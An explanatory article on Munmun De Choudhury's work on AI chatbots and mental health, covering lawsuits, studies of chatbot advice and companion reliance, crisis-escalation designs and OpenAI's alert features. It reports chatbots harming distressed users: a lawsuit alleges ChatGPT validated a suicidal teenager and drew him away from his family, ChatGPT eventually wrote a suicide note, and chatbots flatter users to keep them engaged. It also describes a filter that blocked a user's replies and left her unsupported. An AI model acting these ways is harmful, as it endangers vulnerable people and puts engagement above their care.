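# Munmun De Choudhury's public calls for safeguards on AI chatbots and mental health

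## Who is Munmun De Choudhury, and what worries her about chatbots?

Munmun De Choudhury is a computer scientist who studies how online technology affects mental health. She is a professor in the School of Interactive Computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. According to the university, she directs the Social Dynamics and Well-Being Laboratory and often advises governments and the media. Since 2023 she has also spoken and written about chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. She thinks these chatbots can help people who lack support but can also harm people in distress, so she calls for safeguards.

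Her earlier work was on social media. In 2013, two years after her doctorate, she and three co-authors published "Predicting Depression via Social Media", the first paper listed on her faculty page, Georgia Tech's *Munmun De Choudhury*. In another study from that year, she and her colleagues used what women posted online before giving birth to help predict which of them might develop postpartum depression. One of the most telling signs was the use of words like "I" and "me", according to a New York Times passage in an older university profile, also titled Georgia Tech's *Munmun De Choudhury*. By 2019 she was co-writing papers on the methodological gaps and ethical tensions in this kind of inference.

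De Choudhury had spent about a decade studying what people in distress type into companies' products before those products could hold conversations. That makes her an obvious person for reporters to call, and for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to invite onto its advisory council on well-being in October 2025.

### Why people in distress use chatbots

Much of the debate concerns general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which their makers do not sell as health products. People use them for emotional support anyway. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) pointed to low cost, immediacy and perceived privacy as reasons, and noted that 40% of the adolescents in question get no mental health care. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, says that many people feel they would burden others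 with their struggles, and that a chatbot is free, always available and nonjudgmental.

Using AI for mental health support is now common. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had done so. The Brown researchers found in late 2025 that more than one in ten American adolescents and young adults, and about one in five of those aged 18 to 21, were asking LLMs for mental health advice.

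Other surveys give much lower numbers. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, put the figure at nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. These percentages measure different things, because Gawel's third is a share of people who already use generative AI, and "emotional support" covers far more than a request for help with a mental health problem. In both the English figures and the American adult figures, the people in most difficulty use chatbots more.

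In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.07% show signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, applied those rates to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI then claimed and got about 1.2 million people a week in the first group and 560,000 in the second. The figures don't measure how many of these people leave the conversation better or worse off.

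More Americans say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support, according to Yam's (2026) *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, written for the Pew Research Center.

### Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg

Two deaths did a good deal to shape that debate.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with homework. Tuquero uses court records and transcripts his family provided to trace how his conversations changed. By March 2025 he was telling the chatbot that it was his only friend and, by his family's account, spending around four hours a day on ChatGPT. He died by suicide in April.

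His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death that August. They say ChatGPT acted as their son's "suicide coach", validating whatever he said, supplying harmful information when he asked for it, and drawing him away from his family. They also say that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, the chatbot discouraged his plan for making that happen and offered its conversation with him as the first place where someone would really see him.

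OpenAI told the court that Adam's death was a tragedy but that it was not responsible for the harm the family alleged. It said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken terms of use that prohibit using the product for suicide or self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In a public statement, the company called the family's excerpts selective and said it had filed the full transcripts under seal.

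Both descriptions of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can refer a user to a helpline a hundred times and, between referrals, produce replies that give him reasons to stay in the chat. Whether those replies caused his death is a separate question, and the case was still pending when Tuquero wrote in December 2025.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst who had moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found a log of nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had used a prompt that circulated on Reddit to set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry, and had told it about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents, her friend and her human therapist.

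ChatGPT suggested that she get professional help and gave her the number of the 988 crisis line, though nobody knows whether she called. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her and complied the third time. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, does not say that the chatbot urged her daughter on. She mostly objects that it never assessed how great the risk was and did not challenge what her daughter said about herself. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) also pointed out that ChatGPT alerted nobody, whereas the law would have obliged a human therapist to report the danger.

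The family chose not to sue, so OpenAI has not responded in court. The company told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking, that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care, and that it continues to strengthen the chatbot's responses with advice from mental health experts.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships with real people, and that "she might be alive today". But Reiley also says her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart, so she might have told no one. A single chat log can't show which would have happened.

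John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, said on a panel in January 2026 that researchers have no list of the harms chatbots cause and no method for measuring them. De Choudhury moderated the panel, which the National Academy of Medicine summarises in *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Neither Tuquero nor NPR reports any comment from her on either death.

### "Better than not having any connection at all"

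Her best-known remark on the subject was hopeful, and she made it before either story was widely known. In April 2025 she told the New York Times that "human connection is valuable", but that for people who do not have it, a parasocial connection with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all". The article also appeared in The Star as *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). A parasocial connection is a one-sided bond, such as one with a media figure or a chatbot.

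The chatbot in that article was Therabot, not ChatGPT. Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot for therapy and tested it in a clinical trial. They trained the first version on peer support websites, and it produced expressions of despair. A second version, trained on psychotherapy training footage, tended to trace every problem to the user's parents. The team then spent three years writing its own scenarios and evidence-based replies, with more than 100 people contributing. When a user brings up suicide or self-harm, Therabot points them to a national hotline, and during the trial a human reviewed every message it sent.

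Symptoms fell by 51% among participants with depression. But the control group received no treatment, so in Torous's view the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT or a game of Tetris would have worked as well. The finding relevant to De Choudhury's remark is that participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with human providers. That bond is often among the best predictors of whether therapy works.

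In the Ars Technica article *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*, Belanger (2025) cited the remark as a sign that De Choudhury "seemed optimistic" about AI's benefits for mental health. That is fair, but her claim is narrow. She said only that a machine "can" be better than nothing for people who lack human connection. Her reasoning seems to be that connection is valuable and that a machine can supply a little of it to people who have none. The shortage of care makes this more than hypothetical, since fewer than a third of Americans live in communities with enough mental health providers to meet local demand.

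On its face, the remark does not apply to Rottenberg, who had a therapist, attentive parents and a close friend. It may not apply to Raine either, since he had a family around him, though he called ChatGPT his only friend.

The main objection is that this argument treats a person's isolation as fixed, when the chatbot may be part of what keeps them isolated. If someone would otherwise have phoned a friend in the third bad week, the chatbot should be compared with that phone call, and it may well be worse. OpenAI itself warned in a 2024 report on GPT-4o, the model Raine used, that social relationships with the AI might reduce users' "need for human interaction". Panellists at the January 2026 event said that simulated relationships can help people who are lonely or marginalised, but can also replace human ones entirely.

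A second worry is dependence, which could harm even someone with no human relationships to lose. Wright argues that general-purpose chatbots flatter users and rarely push back because their business model is to keep people engaged for as long as possible. Nick Jacobson, the senior author of the Therabot study, considers his users' attachment an asset, but only if the chatbot enforces appropriate boundaries.

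The evidence on loneliness is mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Consumer Research, supports De Choudhury's reasoning. It found that AI companions (chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant) do relieve loneliness. But in its research on emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, though it cautioned that the correlation does not establish cause. Loneliness may instead lead people to talk to chatbots for longer.

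The most awkward result for her comes from a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people design and talk to virtual characters. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who used such tools to make virtual friends had a poor sense of well-being. Those are roughly the people her remark was about. The same doubt about cause applies, since people with few friends often feel worse to begin with. The English survey suggests that teenagers mostly use chatbots alongside other help rather than in place of it.

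On balance, the remark holds up for people who truly have no one. It is a poor guide to how a general-purpose chatbot should treat everyone else, because the company running it mostly cannot tell which users have no one.

### Delusions and artificial people

Chatbots may also affect what people believe. Craig (2026) describes clinicians at Columbia University who are studying how ChatGPT and similar tools may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable users. De Choudhury's own view is less clear than her list of press appearances suggests. That list, from Georgia Tech, includes a New York Times article on the subject, "How Bad Are A.I. Delusions? We Asked People Treating Them", but the passage it reproduces only describes OpenAI's expert council and does not quote her.

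De Choudhury has also spoken about a related problem, AI that imitates people. Georgia Tech's *When AI Blurs Reality*, from August 2025, covers deepfakes, virtual influencers and the synthetic personas on services like Character.AI. In it, she warned that such content can distort people's sense of reality, feeding anxiety and unhappy comparisons with others, and that it wears away "our basic belief in what others present as true". She thinks adolescents and people with mental health problems may be especially susceptible. She thinks people who are under stress or socially isolated may be too, because synthetic content often confirms what they already believe or "fills gaps in social connection".

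In April, De Choudhury had described a gap in someone's social life as the reason a bond with a machine might do them good. By August, she also saw it as a reason they might be deceived. The two views are in some tension but compatible, and together they describe her worry fairly well, which is that the people with the most to gain from a convincing artificial companion are also the least protected against it. The article cites no study for the point about isolation and deepfakes, so that point is best read as expert judgement.

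In that article, she considered labels on AI-generated content necessary but insufficient. She said platforms should also invest in user-centred design and digital literacy, and be open about how their algorithms surface such content. She was particularly concerned about online mental health communities, where people rely on one another's lived experience and often feel "overwhelmed or deceived" when they come across synthetic content whose origin is unclear.

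## What has her research found about chatbots and people in distress?

De Choudhury worked out much of her position on chatbots in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. In *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health*, De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar (2023) asked whether and how LLMs should be used in mental health care. They based their arguments on a review of other people's studies and ran no experiment of their own, so the article is more useful for identifying possible harms than for estimating how often they occur.

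### Benefits and harms at four levels

Public health researchers often use a "social ecological model", which places a person inside widening circles of influence. De Choudhury and her co-authors took four uses of LLMs that the psychiatrist Tom Insel had proposed and assigned one to each circle.

The article centres on the person seeking care, who might use a chatbot as a therapist. The benefit is wider access to care, since more than half of US counties have no psychiatrist. But a chatbot cannot feel empathy for a client or hear a change in tone of voice, and much of therapy depends on the bond between therapist and client. The article opens with a paraphrased post by someone who vented to ChatGPT, was told to get help, and felt mocked.

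That person's caregivers include the volunteers who answer the 988 crisis line. An LLM could match callers with suitable volunteers or suggest wording during a call. Training it would require records of past crisis conversations, and callers who know they are being recorded may hold back. In 2022 Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline, caused alarm by sharing conversation data with a for-profit spinoff without users' consent.

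In the next circle, institutions, a psychiatrist could use an LLM to find out how similar patients had responded to a drug, but it is unclear who is liable if its suggestion is wrong. In the outermost circle, society, LLMs could summarise remote therapy sessions and spare clinicians some paperwork. They could also copy old biases. Psychiatric screening may already over-diagnose Black patients with schizophrenia, and a model trained on the resulting records may do the same.

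The part on institutions says that "administrative models" predict suicidal behaviour with only 50% accuracy. That figure comes from a 2020 review of suicide prediction models by Ronald Kessler and colleagues, published two years before ChatGPT came out. Those models forecast who will become suicidal, while a chatbot has to recognise that someone is writing about suicide now, which is probably easier. So the paper does not support the claim that chatbots detect suicidal behaviour about half the time.

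The authors conclude that no LLM can replace a human therapist, however well its makers tune it. They make these recommendations:

- Clinicians and other human experts should make the final decisions and keep their legal and ethical duties to patients. Health services need clear procedures for checking what an LLM recommends, above all in a crisis.
- Designers should build systems in which the human and the LLM work as partners, and either can take the lead or ask the other for input.
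- Those who collect training data should invest in realistic datasets, obtain informed consent, and protect the records from breaches.
- Developers should take responsibility for users' safety, for example by publishing the results of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).
- Developers should also disclose what data they used, how they tested the model, and in which situations.
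- Regulators should adapt their rules to particular health uses and to changes in the technology. Continuous monitoring, external audits and benchmark tests should back the rules up.
- Independent bodies should set and enforce standards for each of the four uses. Something like the clearance process that the US Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines could extend to LLM tools for mental health.
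- Legal, privacy and security teams should check their organisations' policies against state and federal law, including on liability and payment.
- Researchers and advocates should establish which tools work and for whom, and help patients and practitioners tell good ones from bad.
- Patients, caregivers, clinicians and administrators should all get teaching in the basics of generative AI.

Most of the list assumes a product built for care, usually with a clinician nearby. Developers' duties, for instance, fall on those who make "LLM-based mental health tools". The list therefore fits hospital software better than ChatGPT, the chatbot that most people confide in. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a mental health tool, though the authors knew that people in distress were already using it.

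### "The Typing Cure"

Her next study, *The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024), examined how people understand and use LLM chatbots when they want support. De Choudhury is the last of the four authors. The team interviewed 21 people by video for about an hour each. Participants were aged 21 to 62 and came from every inhabited continent. The team found many of them through social media, including Reddit forums on chatbots and on peer support. All but three reported a mental health or developmental condition, in some cases self-diagnosed.

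The participants had all first opened a chatbot for reasons other than their mental health, such as curiosity or help with programming, and later turned to it in a bad moment. Andre (the names are pseudonyms) remembered feeling depressed when no psychologist was available and the subject seemed too heavy to burden a friend with.

The absence of judgement helped participants most. João had stopped confiding in people after a therapist passed on his secrets. Gabriel liked being able to delete the conversation and start again if he ever felt judged. Mina, a bisexual woman in South Korea, found ChatGPT more accepting than her parents. Participants with ADHD also had the chatbot break tasks into small steps, and two men lost weight with its guidance. Participants mostly used chatbots to fill gaps in their other care.

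The harms were more varied. Ashwini, overwhelmed by work, needed someone to tell her to rest but got productivity tips. In Nigeria, a chatbot told Umar to see a therapist, though he said there are hardly any where he lives and that people there would first suggest prayer. Qiao had lost trust in people after childhood trauma and told her chatbot that she loved it. When an update made it less likely to talk to her as a lover, she became afraid of losing it.

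Dayo's experience poses the most difficult problem for anyone who wants stronger safeguards. When she typed something about suicide, ChatGPT showed a red warning and no reply, even after she refreshed the page. She felt alone and unsupported. The filter may well have kept dangerous text off her screen, but it also left her without help when she raised the subject.

The researchers use these accounts to develop the idea of "therapeutic alignment", which means aligning an LLM with values that support a distressed person's healing and wider well-being. They take these values from research on what different psychotherapies have in common, such as a trusting alliance, empathy, acceptance, and a shared explanation of what is wrong. In their view, users help to create this alignment, so it is not simply something a chatbot has or lacks. Some participants found the chatbot's acceptance safe, while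 others found it fake.

This concept of alignment is useful as a vocabulary for design but harder to use as a standard, because if alignment depends partly on the user, a company cannot fully test for it before release. A developer might also misuse the concept by citing users who feel accepted as proof of alignment. But a good therapist who accepts a client also knows when to push back, and some participants worried that a chatbot's constant validation could affirm harmful behaviour.

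Song and colleagues give more concrete design advice, calling for sessions with clear end points, plain statements of what the chatbot cannot do, and smaller models tuned to particular cultures. They also tell designers to assume that people will use a general-purpose technology for mental health if they can. This fills much of the gap in the 2023 list, because the duty then covers ChatGPT.

Interviews capture only what users notice and are willing to describe. Someone who has slowly stopped calling friends may not connect it with the chatbot, and people in the worst state are unlikely to volunteer. The authors suggest that future studies recruit people who have had harmful experiences. The products participants discussed, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, have also changed, so their complaints about particular features are out of date.

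### Questions about psychiatric drugs

Users can feel helped by bad advice, so *Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2025) assessed the advice itself by comparing chatbot answers with a doctor's. According to Georgia Tech, De Choudhury led the study with Mohit Chandra, a doctoral student.

The team collected Reddit posts from 2019 that mentioned psychiatric drugs and unpleasant symptoms. Two doctors and a medical student then judged which of 239 posts asked about an adverse drug reaction. At first, all three agreed on only 48% of the posts, but they eventually settled on 133 as questions about adverse reactions. The researchers gave nine LLMs the same task. They also had the models answer the 133 questions, following the same instructions as the most experienced doctor, who wrote the reference answers.

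GPT-4o scored the answers by splitting each one into separate suggestions for reducing harm and checking whether the doctor's answer contained them. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with its results about 95% of the time. "Actionability" is the average of four scores for how practical, relevant, specific and clear the suggestions are. The detection results below are for models given no worked examples.

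| Model | Accuracy in spotting drug reactions | False alarms among the other posts | Suggestions matching the doctor's | Actionability (doctor: 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77% | 42% | 59% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 62% | 65% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 57% | 63% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 62% | 55% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 68% | 64% | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 71% | 59% | 0.42 |
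| OpenBioLLM 70B | 61% | 88% | 71% | 0.44 |
| Med42 70B | 60% | 90% | 62% | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56% | 97% | 62% | 0.43 |

The models rarely missed a real drug reaction, and four caught every one. Nearly all their errors were false alarms. Claude 3 Haiku did barely better than a program that labels every post a drug reaction, which would score 56%. False alarms can do harm, because a frightened patient may stop taking a drug that works. The model that detected reactions best was also among the worst at giving advice, so a company could not safely infer one skill from the other.

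One of the paper's examples appears to concern someone struggling to come off an antidepressant. The doctor sympathizes, says that any change of dose needs close monitoring, and advises the person to see their provider, or to go to a psychiatric emergency department if symptoms become severe. The doctor then discusses ways to taper the drug. The model's suggestions were to consult a professional who knows about withdrawal, get enough sleep, eat well and manage stress. These suggestions don't cover how to taper or when the situation becomes an emergency. The paper doesn't print the model's full reply, but across the whole test the models' emotional tone did not differ significantly from the doctor's. A reader would probably find such a reply kind and sensible.

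Like that example, most of the mismatched suggestions were general lifestyle advice. The best model matched the doctor on 71% of its suggestions, and the other 29% were therefore mostly irrelevant rather than dangerous.

The actionability gap, which averages 12%, should be read with more caution. A model's suggestion earned credit only if it matched the doctor's, while the doctor's own suggestions matched by definition. For OpenBioLLM, 71% of suggestions matched and the practicality score was 0.68, so nearly every matching suggestion also counted as practical. Much of the gap therefore seems to measure disagreement with one doctor. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might have endorsed some of the advice marked as mismatched.

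All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot would answer today. Newer tests cover suicide risk and eating disorders rather than medication. In May 2026, Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reported results from Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay to improve how their models handle high-risk conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on suicide risk, and GPT-5.2 consistently avoided harmful responses. The models did worse on eating disorders, where the clues were subtler, and their advice tended to get worse as conversations went on. If these results are right, obvious failures are becoming less common, and the remaining ones are harder to catch with a single test question.

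### Reliance on AI companions

De Choudhury co-supervised a November 2026 study of long conversations with chatbots, *From Reliance to Overreliance*. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. They left out histories that were pure role-play.

They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may indicate it and, separately, 35 kinds of harm that can arise from the relationship. Three to five people then coded each history, message by message.

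At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one harm appeared in 10.5% (12 people). The first figure includes ordinary use of these apps. The behaviour found in the most histories was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is what the apps are for, and one example was a user asking a chatbot about its life as a spy. The behaviour that occurred most often was talking about one's private life. More worrying signs were rare. Five histories contained a statement that the user had no need to talk to other people, and one showed a user returning compulsively. Of all the messages the team flagged, 61% came from five histories, so heavy reliance seems to be a problem for a few people rather than a mild condition of many.

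The harms vary just as widely. One of the 12 cases was brief small talk that turned tense over mismatched humour. In another, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. In a third, a user told her AI companion that it had helped keep her alive and that she felt guilty for not giving it more time.

One woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, as most safety advice recommends. She replied that she was beginning to hate herself and could not afford one. For people in roughly her position, a referral may simply be a reminder of what they lack. De Choudhury's argument that a machine can be better than nothing is about them.

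Nguyen and colleagues found that harm often appeared alongside dependence on the chatbot and deference to its judgement. Part of that link comes from their definitions, because they list "emotional dependence" as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. Emotional dependence coincided with a harm 25 times, and in 11 of those cases the harm was dependency.

The team also tested whether open-source LLMs could detect the behaviours automatically. For 12 of the 14, at least one set-up met the authors' standard. But one in five test messages contained the behaviour being tested for, while fewer than one in ten of users' messages in the real histories contained any of the 14. In a live product, a much larger share of a detector's alerts would therefore be false. The authors suggest that companies respond to recurring patterns rather than single messages, and warn that this kind of monitoring could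 itself become surveillance.

### How often, and was it the chatbot?

Interviews and donated chats are good at revealing kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for. A designer testing a suicide filter would check whether it blocks dangerous text, but might never learn that a blank reply made someone feel abandoned. Benchmarks such as the medication test can show where a model's advice differs from an expert's. Neither method can show how often people come to harm.

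The 10.5% in the companion study is a share of histories that adults chose to donate, and it includes only harm visible in the text. Among the histories with usable dates, the median covered less than three hours, which is too short to show a habit forming.

Companies can count on a larger scale, but their published figures don't show how many people chatbots harm either. OpenAI's weekly estimate of users who show signs of suicidal planning, for instance, counts people who bring their distress to the chatbot, whether or not it harms them.

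Slingshot, which makes a therapy chatbot called Ash, came closer to measuring chatbot failures. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reports that the company had an LLM screen 20,000 real conversations, and it flagged 800 as high risk for suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety filter had caught 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the rest, found 80 more that were truly high risk, and judged that Ash had responded appropriately in all but three. The company was evaluating its own product, and the count excludes any danger the LLM missed in the other 19,200 conversations. Still, outside researchers who depend on donated chats cannot run such a check.

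Cause is even harder to establish because, as in the studies of loneliness, feeling worse may be what leads people to lean on a companion. In October 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the potential risks of AI companions "underexplored". Nguyen and colleagues propose following users over time to see whether patterns of overreliance come before harm. That would help establish the order of events, but a third factor, such as a divorce or a lost job, could still cause both. Randomly giving users different versions of a safeguard and comparing how they fare would give a firmer answer, and the companies that run the chatbots are much better placed to do that than a university lab.

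## When does she think a chatbot should stop and bring in a human?

In November 2025 De Choudhury said in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Look to Maker Safer AI Through Google Awards* that a chatbot "will always give a response" and will keep talking for as long as the user wants, which "may not be a good thing for someone in crisis". She wants to know when it should instead "stop and suggest talking to a human". She didn't propose a rule because she was describing a project that might find one.

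Chatbots need such a rule because an LLM replies to whatever the user types, at any hour. A friend gets tired or alarmed, and a helpline volunteer can call a supervisor, but a chatbot won't stop or call for help unless its makers decide in advance what counts as a crisis, whom to bring in, and whether the chat continues in the meantime. Moving a user at risk from the chatbot to a helpline, a clinician or a trusted person is called crisis escalation.

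The business model that Vaile Wright criticised gives companies a reason to delay bringing in a human. But a chatbot that hands users over too readily takes away an option from people with little access to care. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) noted that a good-enough reply at 2 a.m. may be one of the few they have.

Rosa Arriaga, a Georgia Tech colleague who won a grant in the same round, raised the blunter possibility of confining a homework helper to homework. That rule is easy to state, but it would turn away everyone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot because nobody else is available. De Choudhury's approach lets the conversation continue until some point, but that point is hard to determine.

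### Looking for warning signs with clinicians

De Choudhury runs the project, "Exiting Harmful Reliance: Identifying Crises & Care Escalation Needs", with Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang of the University of Southern California. Google, which makes Gemini, funds it. They plan to go through real and synthetic chat transcripts with clinicians and pick out patterns of language that signal risk. De Choudhury is also studying design changes that could prevent conversations from going wrong. The two have apparently published no results from the project so far.

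Real transcripts show how people write, but dangerous ones are rare and hard to obtain. Researchers can generate unlimited synthetic transcripts, but these may not sound like people in distress. Clinicians can help by judging whether they do. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), researchers simulated vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Clinicians then rated a sample of 375 exchanges for the plausibility of the user's message and the safety of the reply. Without the plausibility ratings, a detector might learn to recognize an LLM's imitation of despair and miss real despair.

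Involving clinicians doesn't produce a single right answer, though. For *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians helped turn their judgement into explicit rules for a mental health chatbot. Of 94 test messages, 18 counted as a crisis under the main labels and 26 under an alternative set. If the 26 include the original 18, a detector that flagged only those 18 would score perfectly on the main labels but miss nearly a third of the crises under the alternative set. Similarly, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether particular chatbot replies were desirable.

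In a 2026 viewpoint article, Morrin and his co-authors argue that risk often builds over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. A user may sleep less, see fewer people and think about little besides the chatbot, while no individual message looks unsafe. Searching for risky language could miss much of this unless De Choudhury and Hwang also look at how a person's use changes over time.

OpenAI has tried to address risk that builds gradually with "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In its own tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several chats, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The announcement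 does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

Close clinical oversight is also expensive. Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot, describes its safeguards in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. When Woebot's software detected worrying language, it reminded users that it was not a crisis service and referred them to services staffed by people. A committee that included a clinical psychologist and an outside physician met regularly to review safety. Darcy says the company detected no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users. But she warns that such slow and costly oversight may tempt other companies to act as if no rules applied to them.

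### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's most direct attempt to bring in a human is Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults that it launched in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation and must accept it within a week. Either of them can end the arrangement later.
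2. Automated software looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger.
3. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, the contact gets a brief email, text or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It includes nothing from the chat itself.

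De Choudhury said she was encouraged by the feature and called it "a step forward to human empowerment". Her endorsement carries less weight than an outside assessment would, because OpenAI published it in its launch announcement and she sits on the expert council that informed the work. Still, it fits her wider views. In April 2025 she had defended the chatbot as a substitute when people lack human connection, and here she praises it for helping them reconnect with others.

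But Trusted Contact covers only half of what she asked for in November. It brings in a human, but OpenAI doesn't say in its description that the chat stops. In October 2025 the company published a sample reply to a user who believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts. In it, the chatbot recommends a professional, a friend or the 988 crisis line, then says "Let's keep talking" and asks another question. De Choudhury doesn't appear to have said whether she would want the conversation to end there.

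### Why most alarms would be false

A hypothetical example shows why OpenAI has people review the detector's flags before it notifies the contact. Suppose 1,500 of one million users are at serious risk, which matches OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

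| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At serious risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at serious risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, about 12%, are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but people who are not at risk far outnumber those who are, so even a 1% error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

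If each alarm went straight to a friend or parent, nearly nine in ten would frighten someone needlessly. If reviewers checked the alarms first, confirming 90% of the true ones and dismissing 95% of the false ones, they would send 1,215 correct notices and about 500 mistaken ones, so roughly 71% would be right. But they would also dismiss alarms about 135 people who were in danger, on top of the 150 people the detector missed.

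One drawback of that improvement is a loss of privacy. For every million users, strangers would look at the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who were not at serious risk. The warning in step three also goes out before any human has looked at the conversation, so many people who are in no danger might learn that ChatGPT may contact a friend about them.

Reviewing the 11,335 alarms at five minutes each would also take about 945 hours. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the same detector would raise over 11 million alarms a week, too many for a small team to check. OpenAI can reduce the load by reviewing only users who have named a contact, or by setting a stricter threshold and missing more people. Its launch announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how it has weighed the review load against missed cases.

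### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of a similar system for teenagers, which OpenAI launched in September 2025. Once a parent and teenager link their accounts, software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small OpenAI team reviews what it flags. If the team sees acute distress, it alerts the parent by email, text and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company said it would rather alert parents unnecessarily than miss a real emergency, as HLTH (2025) reported. It was also working on ways to contact the police or emergency services when a life was in danger and it could not reach the parents. Weeks earlier, according to Axios, OpenAI had said it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, for privacy reasons.

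When ChatGPT's parental controls launched, parents could expect an alert hours after a worrying chat, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. In July 2026, OpenAI also began telling parents when their child had broken its rules on violence, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. In August, it announced a new teen mode and alerts about eating disorders.

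OpenAI's parent alerts did poorly in the best outside test of them, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, but none of these accounts triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of earlier sensitive conversations did. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts* (2026) put the total at two alerts from 450 prompts. After the teen mode launched, ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought it should have made.

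OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. It said the alerts can take hours to become active after a family links its accounts, so most of the testing may have been over by then. Common Sense Media conceded that some accounts had not been linked for long enough, but said that others had and that none received a timely alert. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Reuters, includes both positions.

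OpenAI's explanation probably covers some of the missing alerts, but not those for accounts that had been linked long enough. The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. Waiting for a pattern might be reasonable because it reduces false alarms, but it would fail a teenager whose first message on the subject is the serious one. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's stated preference for sending too many alerts over too few.

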